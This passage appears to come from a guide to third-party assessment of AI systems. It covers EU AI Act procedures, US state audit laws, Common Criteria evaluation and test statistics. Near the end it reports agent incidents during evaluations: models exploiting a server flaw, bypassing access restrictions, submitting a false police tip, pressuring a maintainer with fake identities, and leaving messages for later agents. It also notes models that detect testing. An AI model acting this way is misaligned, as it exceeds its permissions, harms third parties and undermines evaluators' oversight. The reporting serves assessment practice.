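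Makers of some toys and boats may skip the notified body if they apply harmonised standards. On a literal reading of the AI Act, AI in these products is never high-risk, because no law obliges the maker to have an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because it would leave Article 43's rule for these makers applying to nobody. The adopted amendment supports their view. It lets makers of high-risk products keep the option of assessing the product themselves, which makes sense only if these products can be high-risk. To use that option, they must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements, so they can't use it until those exist.

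Jacobs and colleagues also objected that assessors of some products would examine the AI but not the company. EU product laws build their assessment procedures from standard modules, lettered A to H. When a manufacturer uses modules B and C, a notified body examines the product's type and the manufacturer ensures that production matches it, but nobody outside the company audits its quality management. Under module H, the notified body assesses the quality system instead. Annex VII combines both checks.

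The argument for assessing both an AI system and the company's processes is that a single test of an opaque system, or of one that keeps learning, does not show how it will behave later. The assessor therefore also has to know how the company deals with changed behaviour and unexpected events. This argument is strongest for systems that learn in use, but software that stays fixed after release can also get worse at its task, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

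The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have added an assessment of quality management for these products, but it would have deleted the sentence that applied Annex VII's rules on data access and extra tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that under module H, an assessor could then have approved a product without examining the AI.

The European Parliament and the Council avoided that outcome in the text they adopted on 8 July 2026, nine days before the article appeared. The new Article 43(3) requires an assessment of quality management, keeps the rules on data, tests and access to the model, and adds surveillance. The criticism therefore applies only to the proposal. Annex VII gives the assessment of quality management to a notified body, but Article 43(3) does not specify who does it when a toy maker lawfully assesses its own product.

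### What changed in July 2026

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

A developer that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. For example, a company could release its hiring software in November 2027 and stay outside the rules for years. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes.

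Machinery has moved from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. For medical devices and the other products still in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where the product's own law already gives equal protection, so that some AI Act requirements need not apply. A medical-device maker should wait for that decision before settling the scope of its assessment.

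The Omnibus also makes it easier for assessment bodies to become notified bodies. A body that wants to assess both medical devices and the AI in them can submit one application and go through one procedure, if the medical-device law offers such a procedure. A body that works under several product laws has to apply only once for the AI Act.

In its application, a body must name the types of AI it wants to assess, using a new list of codes. For the X-ray software, it would need AIP 0111, the code for medical devices, and would add AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. For the stadium software, it would need AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204. Generative AI has its own code, AIH 0301.

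The Commission now has a direct role in some assessments. Its AI Office supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both. Exceptions include systems that police forces provide and most AI in regulated products. If a supervised system needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which the provider pays, and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. This will mostly concern biometric systems, since the other uses in Annex III need no outside assessor.

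### Who may assess in the EU now

A notified body under a product law in Section A, such as the one for medical devices, can temporarily assess the AI in those products if the authority that appointed it has checked that it meets the AI Act's main conditions on independence and competence. According to a recital of the European Union's amending regulation, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

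Oddly, the rules for AI in products do not apply until August 2028, six months after the transitional period ends. Article 43 sets a deadline for applying but does not state that the power lapses on that day, so it is unclear whether a body that has applied on time can continue while it waits for an answer. A manufacturer that plans an assessment for the spring of 2028 should ask its notified body when the body applied and what its national authority has decided.

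The transitional power does not cover biometric systems, so only a body designated under the AI Act can issue an Annex VII certificate for the stadium software. DEKRA, a German testing and certification company, announced in March 2026 that it had accreditation for biometric systems. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but a body can issue certificates under the Act only after a national authority has also notified it to the Commission and the other member states.

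The Commission lists notified bodies in a public database called NANDO. Before signing a contract, a developer should check that the assessor's entry names the AI Act and the right codes. An assessor from outside Europe can act as a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU.

### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) creates the main AI audit duty in the United States. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). New York City's law on hiring tools also requires an independent bias audit, though DLA Piper (2026) calls the Illinois act the only AI law in the country that requires a third-party audit.

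The duty applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Each company must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

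The act bars the developer and the auditor from having any financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. The audit provisions don't require accreditation or state approval, so the developer and anyone who relies on the report have to judge the auditor's competence themselves.

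The auditor gets access to all the materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. But the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These limits make leaks less likely, but they also make it harder for the auditor to compare documents or defend its findings later. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to run the models, so the audit contract should say whether it may.

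The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. A buyer in Illinois will therefore be able to read more of an assessor's reasoning than a buyer who consults the EU database.

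Only the Attorney General can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, small sums for companies of this size. Like the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, the act's audit is not a certification. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

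### California, Virginia and the federal draft

California has chosen a voluntary approach. Senate Bill 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that government recognises to assess AI systems. Before the signing, the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, described a framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. IVOs would need suitable expertise, credible methods and continued independence from the companies they assess. Working groups would help to identify safety standards.

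Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Unlike the Illinois act, neither law requires developers to buy an assessment. Both may still influence the market, because purchasers can ask for an assessment by a recognised body, and developers elsewhere can use the registry to look for an auditor.

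Virginia's Senate Bill 384 only directs state officials to study whether an IVO framework is feasible and what effects it would have, according to DLA Piper. Virginia therefore has no IVO law under which a company could offer assessments.

At the federal level there is only a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the draft would essentially make the rules of New York, Illinois and California federal. It also covers subjects such as workforce development and cybersecurity, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains. It goes further than Illinois on audits because the federal government would license and oversee the IVOs that large frontier developers hire.

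Licensing auditors would close the main gap in the Illinois act, which is that only the developer approves the auditor. But it is hard to decide what a licensed auditor must be able to do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise. But it describes effective assessment of AI as an open problem, because evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend and people disagree about which risks are most important. A licensing office could check an auditor's independence, security and disclosure of methods today, but it would have much more trouble ruling on whether a test for dangerous capabilities is adequate.

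An executive order of December 2025 threatens to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits this approach with narrowing or reversing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois act lets developers comply with a federal law instead of the act if the state designates that law as equivalent and it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

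## Carrying out an assessment, from application to decision

Whether a law or a customer demands the assessment, the assessor needs a procedure for products too complicated to test in full. Computer security has such a procedure in Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards, passport chips and payment terminals. As with AI systems, nobody can try every input to these products, and their makers want to keep the design secret.

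Since February 2025 the EU has had its own certification scheme, the EUCC, based on Common Criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) contains its rules, which replace the member states' national schemes and forbid makers from certifying their own products. CSEC's *Evaluation and Certification* (2023), the handbook of Sweden's certification body for IT security, describes the daily work in more detail. It predates the switch to the EUCC, but the roles are the same. The sponsor, often the maker, applies for the certificate and pays. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a separate certification body oversees the laboratory and decides whether to issue the certificate.

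### Application and scope

To get a certificate for a card payment terminal, for example, the maker first writes a security target, a document that describes the part of the product under evaluation, the threats to it and the security functions that should counter them. The maker can draft the requirements itself or adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set for one type of product. The EUCC recommends several profiles for payment terminals.

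A maker that drafts its own requirements may leave out an awkward component, such as the connection technicians use to update the terminal. The terminal could then pass even if criminals could break in through that connection. A buyer can spot the omission by comparing the security target with the sales brochure. This has become easier because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) requires the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to publish the security target for every certificate.

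The maker also chooses how closely the laboratory will examine the product. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which correspond to two levels under the EUCC.

| Level | What the evaluators add at this level | Attacker the product must resist | EUCC level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Their own tests, the user guidance, a search for publicly known weaknesses | Basic | Substantial |
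| EAL2 | Basic design documents, the maker's test results, a repeat of some of its tests | Basic | Substantial |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage, controls at the development site | Basic | Substantial |
| EAL4 | A more detailed design, part of the source code | Somewhat above basic | High |
| EAL5 | Partly formalised design descriptions, better-structured code | Moderate | High |
| EAL6 and EAL7 | Still more rigorous design evidence | High | High |

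As with the AI Assurance Levels, a higher EAL means that the product was examined more thoroughly, not that it is more secure. A terminal whose maker claims only that it locks after five wrong passwords could reach EAL4 for that one claim. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line. If the maker chooses EAL4, the laboratory and the certification body both need special authorisation. Before granting it, a national authority interviews them and reviews at least one pilot job.

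CSEC recommends that the laboratory do a feasibility study before it accepts the work. The laboratory may conclude that the product is ready, that it needs more preparation or that the evaluation would be pointless. The application then goes to the certification body with the security target and a work plan, which covers the evaluators' competence and the dates for delivering evidence.

An applicant that did not develop the whole product also needs the developer's help, and CSEC warns that late documents can halt an evaluation. Many AI companies are in this position because they build on another firm's model. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), notes that under the AI Act the provider remains responsible for the conformity assessment even if it outsources design or production. Before applying, a company using another firm's model should get the developer's written agreement to supply evidence.

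### Conflicts and contracts

The certification body next checks whether the evaluators can be impartial. Laboratories often know the product already because they helped the maker prepare. CSEC accepts this if different people do the consulting and the evaluation, and the laboratory explains in writing how it keeps them apart. The alternative is to use another laboratory, which costs time but removes the doubt. A check that covers only shareholdings will miss last year's consulting job. To find it, someone has to compare the names in the work plan with those on earlier consulting reports. (The conflict that arises because the maker pays the laboratory is a separate problem.)

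The sponsor signs one contract with the laboratory and another with the certification body. To choose a laboratory, the sponsor can start from Common Criteria's *Licensed Laboratories*, which lists them by country, but should also confirm that the laboratory is authorised for the type of product and the level. The laboratory's contract should cover confidentiality, intellectual property, payment and what happens to the documents afterwards. The certification body reads this contract to check that no term, such as a bonus for a pass, could influence the result.

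A work plan can easily include a deadline for the report but no dates by which the maker must provide documents, equipment and staff. The laboratory then has to rush the tests at the end.

Under the EUCC, the sponsor also promises to advertise the certificate only within its scope and to sell only products "strictly identical" to the one evaluated. An AI developer could hardly promise to sell only identical products without a rule about which changes are allowed under the certificate.

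### Documents, site visit and interviews

The evaluators begin with the security target, because they will measure everything else against it. They then work through the design documents and manuals and give each item a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. An inconclusive verdict means the evidence does not settle the question, and the maker has to supply more.

The laboratory sends its findings to the certification body in a series of partial reports. A certifier comments on each one, and the laboratory answers every comment until the certifier writes "No further comments". If new evidence arrives, the evaluators must reassess every item that depends on it or justify not doing so. As the deadline approaches, they may be tempted to turn an inconclusive verdict into a pass. Successive versions of the report reveal this if the verdict changes without any change to the list of evidence.

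From EAL3 upwards, evaluators normally visit the maker to see whether staff follow the written procedures. They choose which sites to visit and whom to interview. CSEC lets them skip the visit if they made one within the last 18 months and little has changed since. A good interviewer asks a programmer to show who approved a specific change, because almost anyone will say yes when asked whether the company approves changes.

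The certifier may accompany the evaluators on a visit to check that they collect evidence and do not create it. If a manager writes a missing procedure during the visit and the evaluator accepts it, the file's creation date will show that the procedure did not exist beforehand.

### Tests

The evaluators repeat some of the maker's tests, run their own and then try to break into the product. CSEC offers a planning meeting at least five working days before the attack tests, so that a weak plan does not lead to a second round of tests. Even a well-designed test is useless on the wrong product, such as a terminal lent to the laboratory with stricter settings than the ones the maker sells.

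CSEC's *Scheme Note 15 Testing* requires the laboratory to list every variant it tested, how much it tested each one, and who did the testing, where and when. A reader can compare the versions in this list with the version on the certificate. For an AI system, the list should also include the standing instructions, filters and tools that were active during the tests.

### Nonconformities and their correction

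If the evaluators find that the terminal accepts an unsigned software update, the maker can fix only that fault, or it can also find out why its own checks missed it and look for similar faults. The evaluators should insist on this further work if the fault suggests a wider weakness. They then test the corrected version and anything the correction may have affected. Assessors sometimes close a nonconformity because the client has promised to deal with it. A log entry with a closing date but no new evidence shows that this has happened.

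If a nonconformity is found after certification, the European Commission gives the holder at most 30 days to propose a remedy. If the holder does not propose a suitable one, the certification body must suspend or withdraw the certificate. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, or up to a year in total if the national authority agrees, and the holder must inform its customers.

### The decision, the certificate and appeals

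The laboratory's final report gives an overall pass or fail, but the certification body decides whether to issue the EUCC certificate. It can issue one only after the laboratory has finished without objection and it has reviewed the results itself. The certification body must also confirm that the laboratory's reports agree with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly.

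The certification decision is separate from the evaluation because people who have worked with the maker's engineers for months may not want to fail them. The safeguard is incomplete, since the certifier relies heavily on the laboratory's reports and has also followed the evaluation from the start. A small assessment body should choose its decision-maker at the beginning and keep that person out of the evaluation. A file with no questions from the reviewer suggests that the reviewer merely signed it, because months of work on a complex product would normally raise some.

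The certificate names the product, version, holder, laboratory, edition of the standard, assurance level and period of validity, normally five years at most. A longer certification report describes the settings used in the tests and the conditions the evaluators assumed. If they assumed that shop staff always watch the terminal, the certificate is of little use for an unattended ticket machine. The certification body must decide whether the certificate describes the whole product or only the part evaluated. If it names the product without specifying that part, readers can compare the product with the security target to see what the laboratory left out.

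For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company correct factual errors in the draft report and add evidence, with its objections and the auditor's answers on record. Remaining disputes would go to arbitration or a similar process without delaying the audit. An assessment body should have appeals heard by someone who took no part in the evaluation or the decision. An appeal can turn into bargaining, which has probably happened if the conclusions soften between the draft and the final report and the file contains no new evidence. People who use the product also need a way to complain, since they may discover faults that the applicant does not want to report.

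### How long it takes and what it costs

Canada's programme expects a laboratory to finish within six months of a product officially entering evaluation, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions*. Laboratories can ask for more time, and earlier preparation does not count towards the six months. *Common Criteria EAL4+*, an advertisement from the laboratory CCLab, offers an evaluation in four months, though perhaps only a well-prepared customer could achieve that.

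Prices are harder to establish. An undated University of Texas at Austin lecture, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, put an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. These figures date from when the United States had ten laboratories and are too old to budget from, but they suggest how steeply costs can rise with the depth of the evaluation.

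A scheme owner that needs predictable costs can limit the evaluators' time. The European standard EN 17640 sets the skills and estimated work for each task, according to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*. Evaluators may then run out of time before they find a well-hidden flaw, so the certificate should state how long they worked.

### When nobody can test the whole product

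Evaluators check only a sample of a complex product. They read part of the source code, visit some of the sites and, at Common Criteria assurance levels EAL2 to EAL6, repeat only some of the maker's tests. A sample can easily miss a rare fault, and it is much weaker evidence if the maker chose it.

Repeating the developer's tests takes less work than inventing new ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes assessors concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A repeat can expose scoring errors, or a result that depends on the exact wording of a question. It does not show whether the test measures the right thing. For example, a test of biological knowledge may be a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon. Someone therefore also has to review the test's design,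 although that review will not find mistakes in how the developer ran the test.

Evaluators can also assess components separately. If the terminal contains a certified chip, the laboratory can reuse the chip's results and concentrate on the rest. This saves a lot of work, but the laboratory can miss faults that arise only when the parts interact.

Finally, evaluators rely on design evidence. The source code can show that the terminal checks a signature before every update, which successful updates alone could not prove. Common Criteria depends on such evidence at its higher levels, and this is where the comparison with AI is weakest. The code that runs a neural network reveals little about what the network has learned, and its parameters are very hard to interpret. An AI assessor can examine the developer's reasoning from test results to safety claims, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes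 that documents describe the intended design, not how the system works in practice. AI assessors therefore have to depend more on tests, including deliberate attacks, whose results vary with the attackers' skill, and they could not provide the assurance that the label "EAL5" implies.

### What an AI assessor needs to see

The access an assessor needs depends on the claim. The examples here draw on the kinds of access that Brundage and colleagues list.

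| Material | What it helps the assessor find out | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| The system, through an interface with generous usage limits | How it behaves in use | Test accounts whose contents the developer cannot read |
| A version without safety filters | What could happen if the filters fail | Monitored computers supplied by the developer |
| The model's parameters and internal activity | Whether there are faults that ordinary tests miss | A secure room or a sealed computing environment |
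| Training and computing records | Whether test material was in the training data; whether there are undisclosed models | Reading on the developer's premises |
| Logs, incident reports and records of decisions | What went wrong in use and how the company responded | Removal of personal data |
| Staff | Whether people follow the written procedures | Private interviews; a protected channel for whistleblowers |

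Developers and auditors disagree about how much of this to hand over. The Frontier Model Forum recommends sharing only the minimum information necessary and wants to protect training data and model parameters. Its members have an obvious interest in limiting access, but theft is a real risk because a stolen model could be very valuable. Brundage and colleagues want access in proportion to the risk and the level of assurance. The minimum is hard to set in advance because an assessor often cannot know what is necessary until something looks wrong. A sensible contract lists the access needed for each requirement and lets the assessor ask for more, with a quick route to an independent mediator.

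If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. The audit report should at least name the missing material and the claims the auditor could not check.

Assessors can use a "clean team", a practice from company takeovers in which a few people see the secret material and take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Several auditors can each examine a different part, but a lead auditor then has to make sure that nothing is missed. Confidentiality agreements should make the assessor liable for leaks. Technical protection is less mature. Software called PySyft protects both the model and the test material, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems outside normal service.

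The assessor's test questions are also secret, so the developer should agree not to view, keep or train on them without permission. The assessor can plant distinctive phrases in the questions and check later whether a new model has learned them.

AI certification should follow the EUCC's rule on confidentiality, which lets a maker remove trade secrets from the public security target but not information that readers need to understand the scope of the evaluation. Otherwise, confidentiality could make the published result meaningless.

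### A model scope statement

The statement below uses the wrist X-ray software as an example, with invented dates and details. The file fingerprint is a code computed from the model file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

| Item | Text on the certificate |
|---|---|
| Version | Wrist-fracture software 3.2, with the model file whose fingerprint appears in the annex |
| Configuration | Delivered settings, including the cut-off for flagging an X-ray; hardware named in manual 3.2 |
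| Intended use | Flagging suspected wrist fractures on X-rays of adults, for a doctor who reads every image |
| Requirement and result | The software met the scheme's 2026 accuracy requirement: at least 90% of fractures flagged and 80% of healthy wrists left unflagged, on clear, noisy and slightly rotated images |
| Evidence | Laboratory tests on the scheme's sealed images in March 2027; review of training records; interviews with six staff. The assessor did not examine the model's parameters |
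| Exclusions | Children; wrists in plaster; other bones; use without a doctor; resistance to hackers; the developer's other products and its management system |
| Validity | 1 May 2027 to 30 April 2029 |
| Earlier expiry | The certificate ends at once if the holder changes the model, the cut-off or the image processing without the certification body's written agreement. It also ends if the holder withholds a serious fault, or if checks in use show that the software no longer meets the requirement |

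## Testing the AI system and reading the result

According to its scope statement, the wrist X-ray software met the accuracy requirement on the scheme's sealed images. How much a hospital can conclude from that depends on where the images came from, how many there were, and whether the laboratory set the pass rule before it saw any results.

### From the intended use to a sample

The assessor first turns the software's intended use into a test population, the full set of cases to which the result should apply. Here it is every wrist X-ray that hospitals take of adults without plaster casts, on the equipment the manual names. The assessor then picks X-rays at random from a list, such as all the eligible X-rays from twelve hospitals in one year. A teaching collection would be easier to obtain, but it contains too many textbook fractures, so the software would probably score better on it than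 on X-rays from routine hospital work.

A random sample may include only a few people over 80 or a few images from a rare scanner. If the certificate includes a claim about such a group, the assessor has to draw enough cases from that group separately.

The assessor can include extra fractures in the test set, because the requirement has separate measures for fractures and healthy wrists. But the laboratory then cannot use that set to state how often the software's flags are right. Suppose the software flags 92% of fractures and 20% of healthy wrists. If half the test images show a fracture, 82% of its flags are right. In a hospital where one image in ten shows a fracture, only 34% are right, and the doctors will spend much of their time checking false alarms.

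For the bank's customer-service assistant, the population is the questions customers will ask about opening hours and fees. Call records are a good source of test questions, and much better than questions written by the developer, because real customers misspell things, ask two questions at once and leave out the type of account.

### How many cases must pass

Suppose the assistant must quote a wrong fee in fewer than 1% of its answers. If its true failure rate is *p*, it passes any one case with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor wants a system at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test:

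(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a system must pass 299 cases without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up). For a limit of 0.1%, the number is 2,995. When the limit is small, a buyer can estimate the number by dividing 3 by the limit. A supplier that reports no failures in 150 cases has therefore shown a rate below about 2%. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million cases, so testing alone can seldom rule out rare disasters.

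"95% confidence" means that a system at or above the limit would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, since that also depends on how many of the systems that makers submit are bad.

The rule is hard on makers. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% is twice as good as the requirement demands, yet it passes the 299-case test only about 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 5,800 cases. Allowing a failure makes the test fairer, but it also needs more cases. With one failure allowed, the chance of passing is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

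(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

At the 1% limit, the smallest *n* that satisfies this is 473.

| Failures allowed (limit 1%) | Independent cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The scheme should allow some failures if a program can mark the answers, because the extra cases then cost little. If an expert has to mark each answer, the maker may prefer to test only 299 cases and accept the risk that a single failure means the system isn't certified.

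The same problem arises with the wrist software, which must have a 95% confidence interval whose lower end is at least 90%. In a test set with 400 fractures, the software must flag at least 372, or 93%, to pass. Software with a true detection rate of 92% will pass only about one time in four, and software with a rate of 95% will pass about 97% of the time. The set would need about 2,200 fractures for the 92% software to have a nine-in-ten chance of passing. These figures cover one measure in one run, but the software must pass on both measures in every run.

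### Why similar prompts count for less

This arithmetic assumes that the test cases are independent. Test writers often break that assumption by writing thirty questions and having a program rephrase each one ten times. If the assistant has the wrong overdraft fee, it will probably fail most of the ten versions of the overdraft question, so the other nine add little information to the first.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the results within a group are unrelated and 1 if the whole group always passes or fails together. In a group of *m* prompts, each result has its own variance and also varies together with the other *m* − 1. The variance of the average is therefore 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent prompts. Dividing the number of prompts by this factor gives the effective sample size:

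*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For 299 prompts in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the prompts provide as much information as about 107 independent ones. If the system passes them all, the laboratory can then conclude that the failure rate is below about 2.8%, not 1%. To support the 1% claim, it needs either 840 prompts in 84 groups or 299 prompts on unrelated points.

The formula is only approximate for a test that allows no failures, and it requires a value for the correlation. The laboratory can estimate the correlation from a pilot only if the pilot produces some failures. Without an estimate, a cautious assessor counts groups instead of prompts. If thirty groups produce no failures, the assessor can conclude that the failure rate is below about 10%. The same problem arises with X-rays if the test set contains two views of one wrist or many images from a single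 hospital.

### Fixing the rule and reporting the result

Before the test, the laboratory should write down how many questions it will use and how many failures it will allow, and give the plan to the certification body. Suppose it plans to pass the assistant if there are no failures in 299 questions, but there is one. One failure in 473 questions would also be enough to pass, so the laboratory tests another 174, finds no more failures, and passes the assistant. Each rule on its own gives a system with a failure rate at the 1% limit a 5% chance of passing, but switching between them raises that to about 7.6%. The scheme also needs a rule on retesting, because a maker with ten fresh attempts would get a system at the limit through about 40% of the time.

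The plan also has to define what counts as a failure. If the assistant times out, the laboratory could record a failure, ask again or leave the question out. All three are defensible, but if the laboratory chooses after seeing the results, it can pick the option that gives the verdict it wants.

A result should then give the sample and the uncertainty as well as the score. For the bank, it might read as follows, with invented figures:

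> The assistant answered 840 questions in 84 groups of ten, drawn at random from the bank's 2026 call records. It quoted no wrong fees. After allowing for similarity within groups (correlation 0.2, from a pilot), this result supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that the assistant quotes a wrong fee in fewer than 1% of such questions. The laboratory left out no questions and would have counted a timeout as a failure.

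"100% accurate in independent testing" describes the same result and is much less use to a buyer.

### Outputs that vary and judges that make mistakes

Unlike a kettle, which will normally pass the same test twice, a language model may answer a question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. According to the Frontier Model Forum, results can also change with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The laboratory therefore has to use the customer's settings and, if rare errors matter, ask each question more than once. If an error appears in one answer out of ten, a single attempt has a 10% chance of finding it, and twenty attempts have an 88% chance.

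Asking thirty questions ten times each yields 300 answers but still tests only thirty cases. The plan should state whether a question fails if any answer is wrong or only if the average is too low. The average is probably the right measure for errors such as quoting a wrong fee, but a single answer that recommends a lethal dose of medicine should be enough to fail the question.

Someone then has to mark the answers. For free text, two people should mark a sample separately using the same written instructions, because frequent disagreement usually means the requirement is too vague. Many laboratories use another AI model to judge the answers because it is cheap, but its mistakes affect how many test cases are needed. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, a true failure rate of 1% is measured as 0.8%, and the laboratory needs 373 cases with no detected failures instead of 299.

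False alarms are an even bigger problem in a test that allows no failures. A judge that wrongly rejects 1% of good answers would fail a perfect system about 95% of the time. A person should therefore check every answer the judge rejects, as well as a random sample of those it passes, to look for failures it missed. It is also sensible to use a judge from a different developer than the system being tested, because closely related models may have the same weaknesses.

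### Deliberate attacks and leaked questions

A random sample of customer questions shows how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, but gives almost no information about what happens when someone tries to make the assistant fail. Assessors check this with adversarial testing, in which skilled people try to get past the assistant's safeguards with methods a real attacker might use.

The formulas above don't apply to these results, because attackers do not pick their prompts at random. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but forty failed attempts may mean either that the system is strong or that the testers were tired. The test report should therefore describe the effort: how many people worked on it, for how long, with what experience and what access to the system. A scheme can then define a pass in the same terms. For example, it could require that two testers with stated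 qualifications each spend ten working days trying to extract another customer's data and find no way to do it. Such a requirement is reasonable, but it can't be converted into a failure rate.

Test questions can leak into a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce the answers without being able to do the task. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to define their own measures rather than merely confirm the company's. Keeping the questions secret helps, but it becomes less effective over time because a developer learns something about them each time it learns its score. The scheme owner should regularly replace part of the set and compare scores on the old and new questions. If both sets are equally hard and a system does much better on the old one, the old questions have probably leaked.

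Some models show signs of detecting when they are being tested, and they may behave differently as a result. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use than it would be for a simple appliance such as a kettle.

### When the system under test can act

Testing an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as running code or filling in forms, can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of case. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government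 agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it used a police tip form to say that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions is likely to miss something, so it is safer to list the permitted ones.

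Anthropic's report is useful as a list of things that can go wrong, but readers can't use it to calculate how often they happened. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published numbers after a more serious incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on seven models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

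Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a usual 95% interval of 11% to 35%, but the interval understates the uncertainty because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, so those runs partly measured how it responds to an impossible task. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

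### Containing the test

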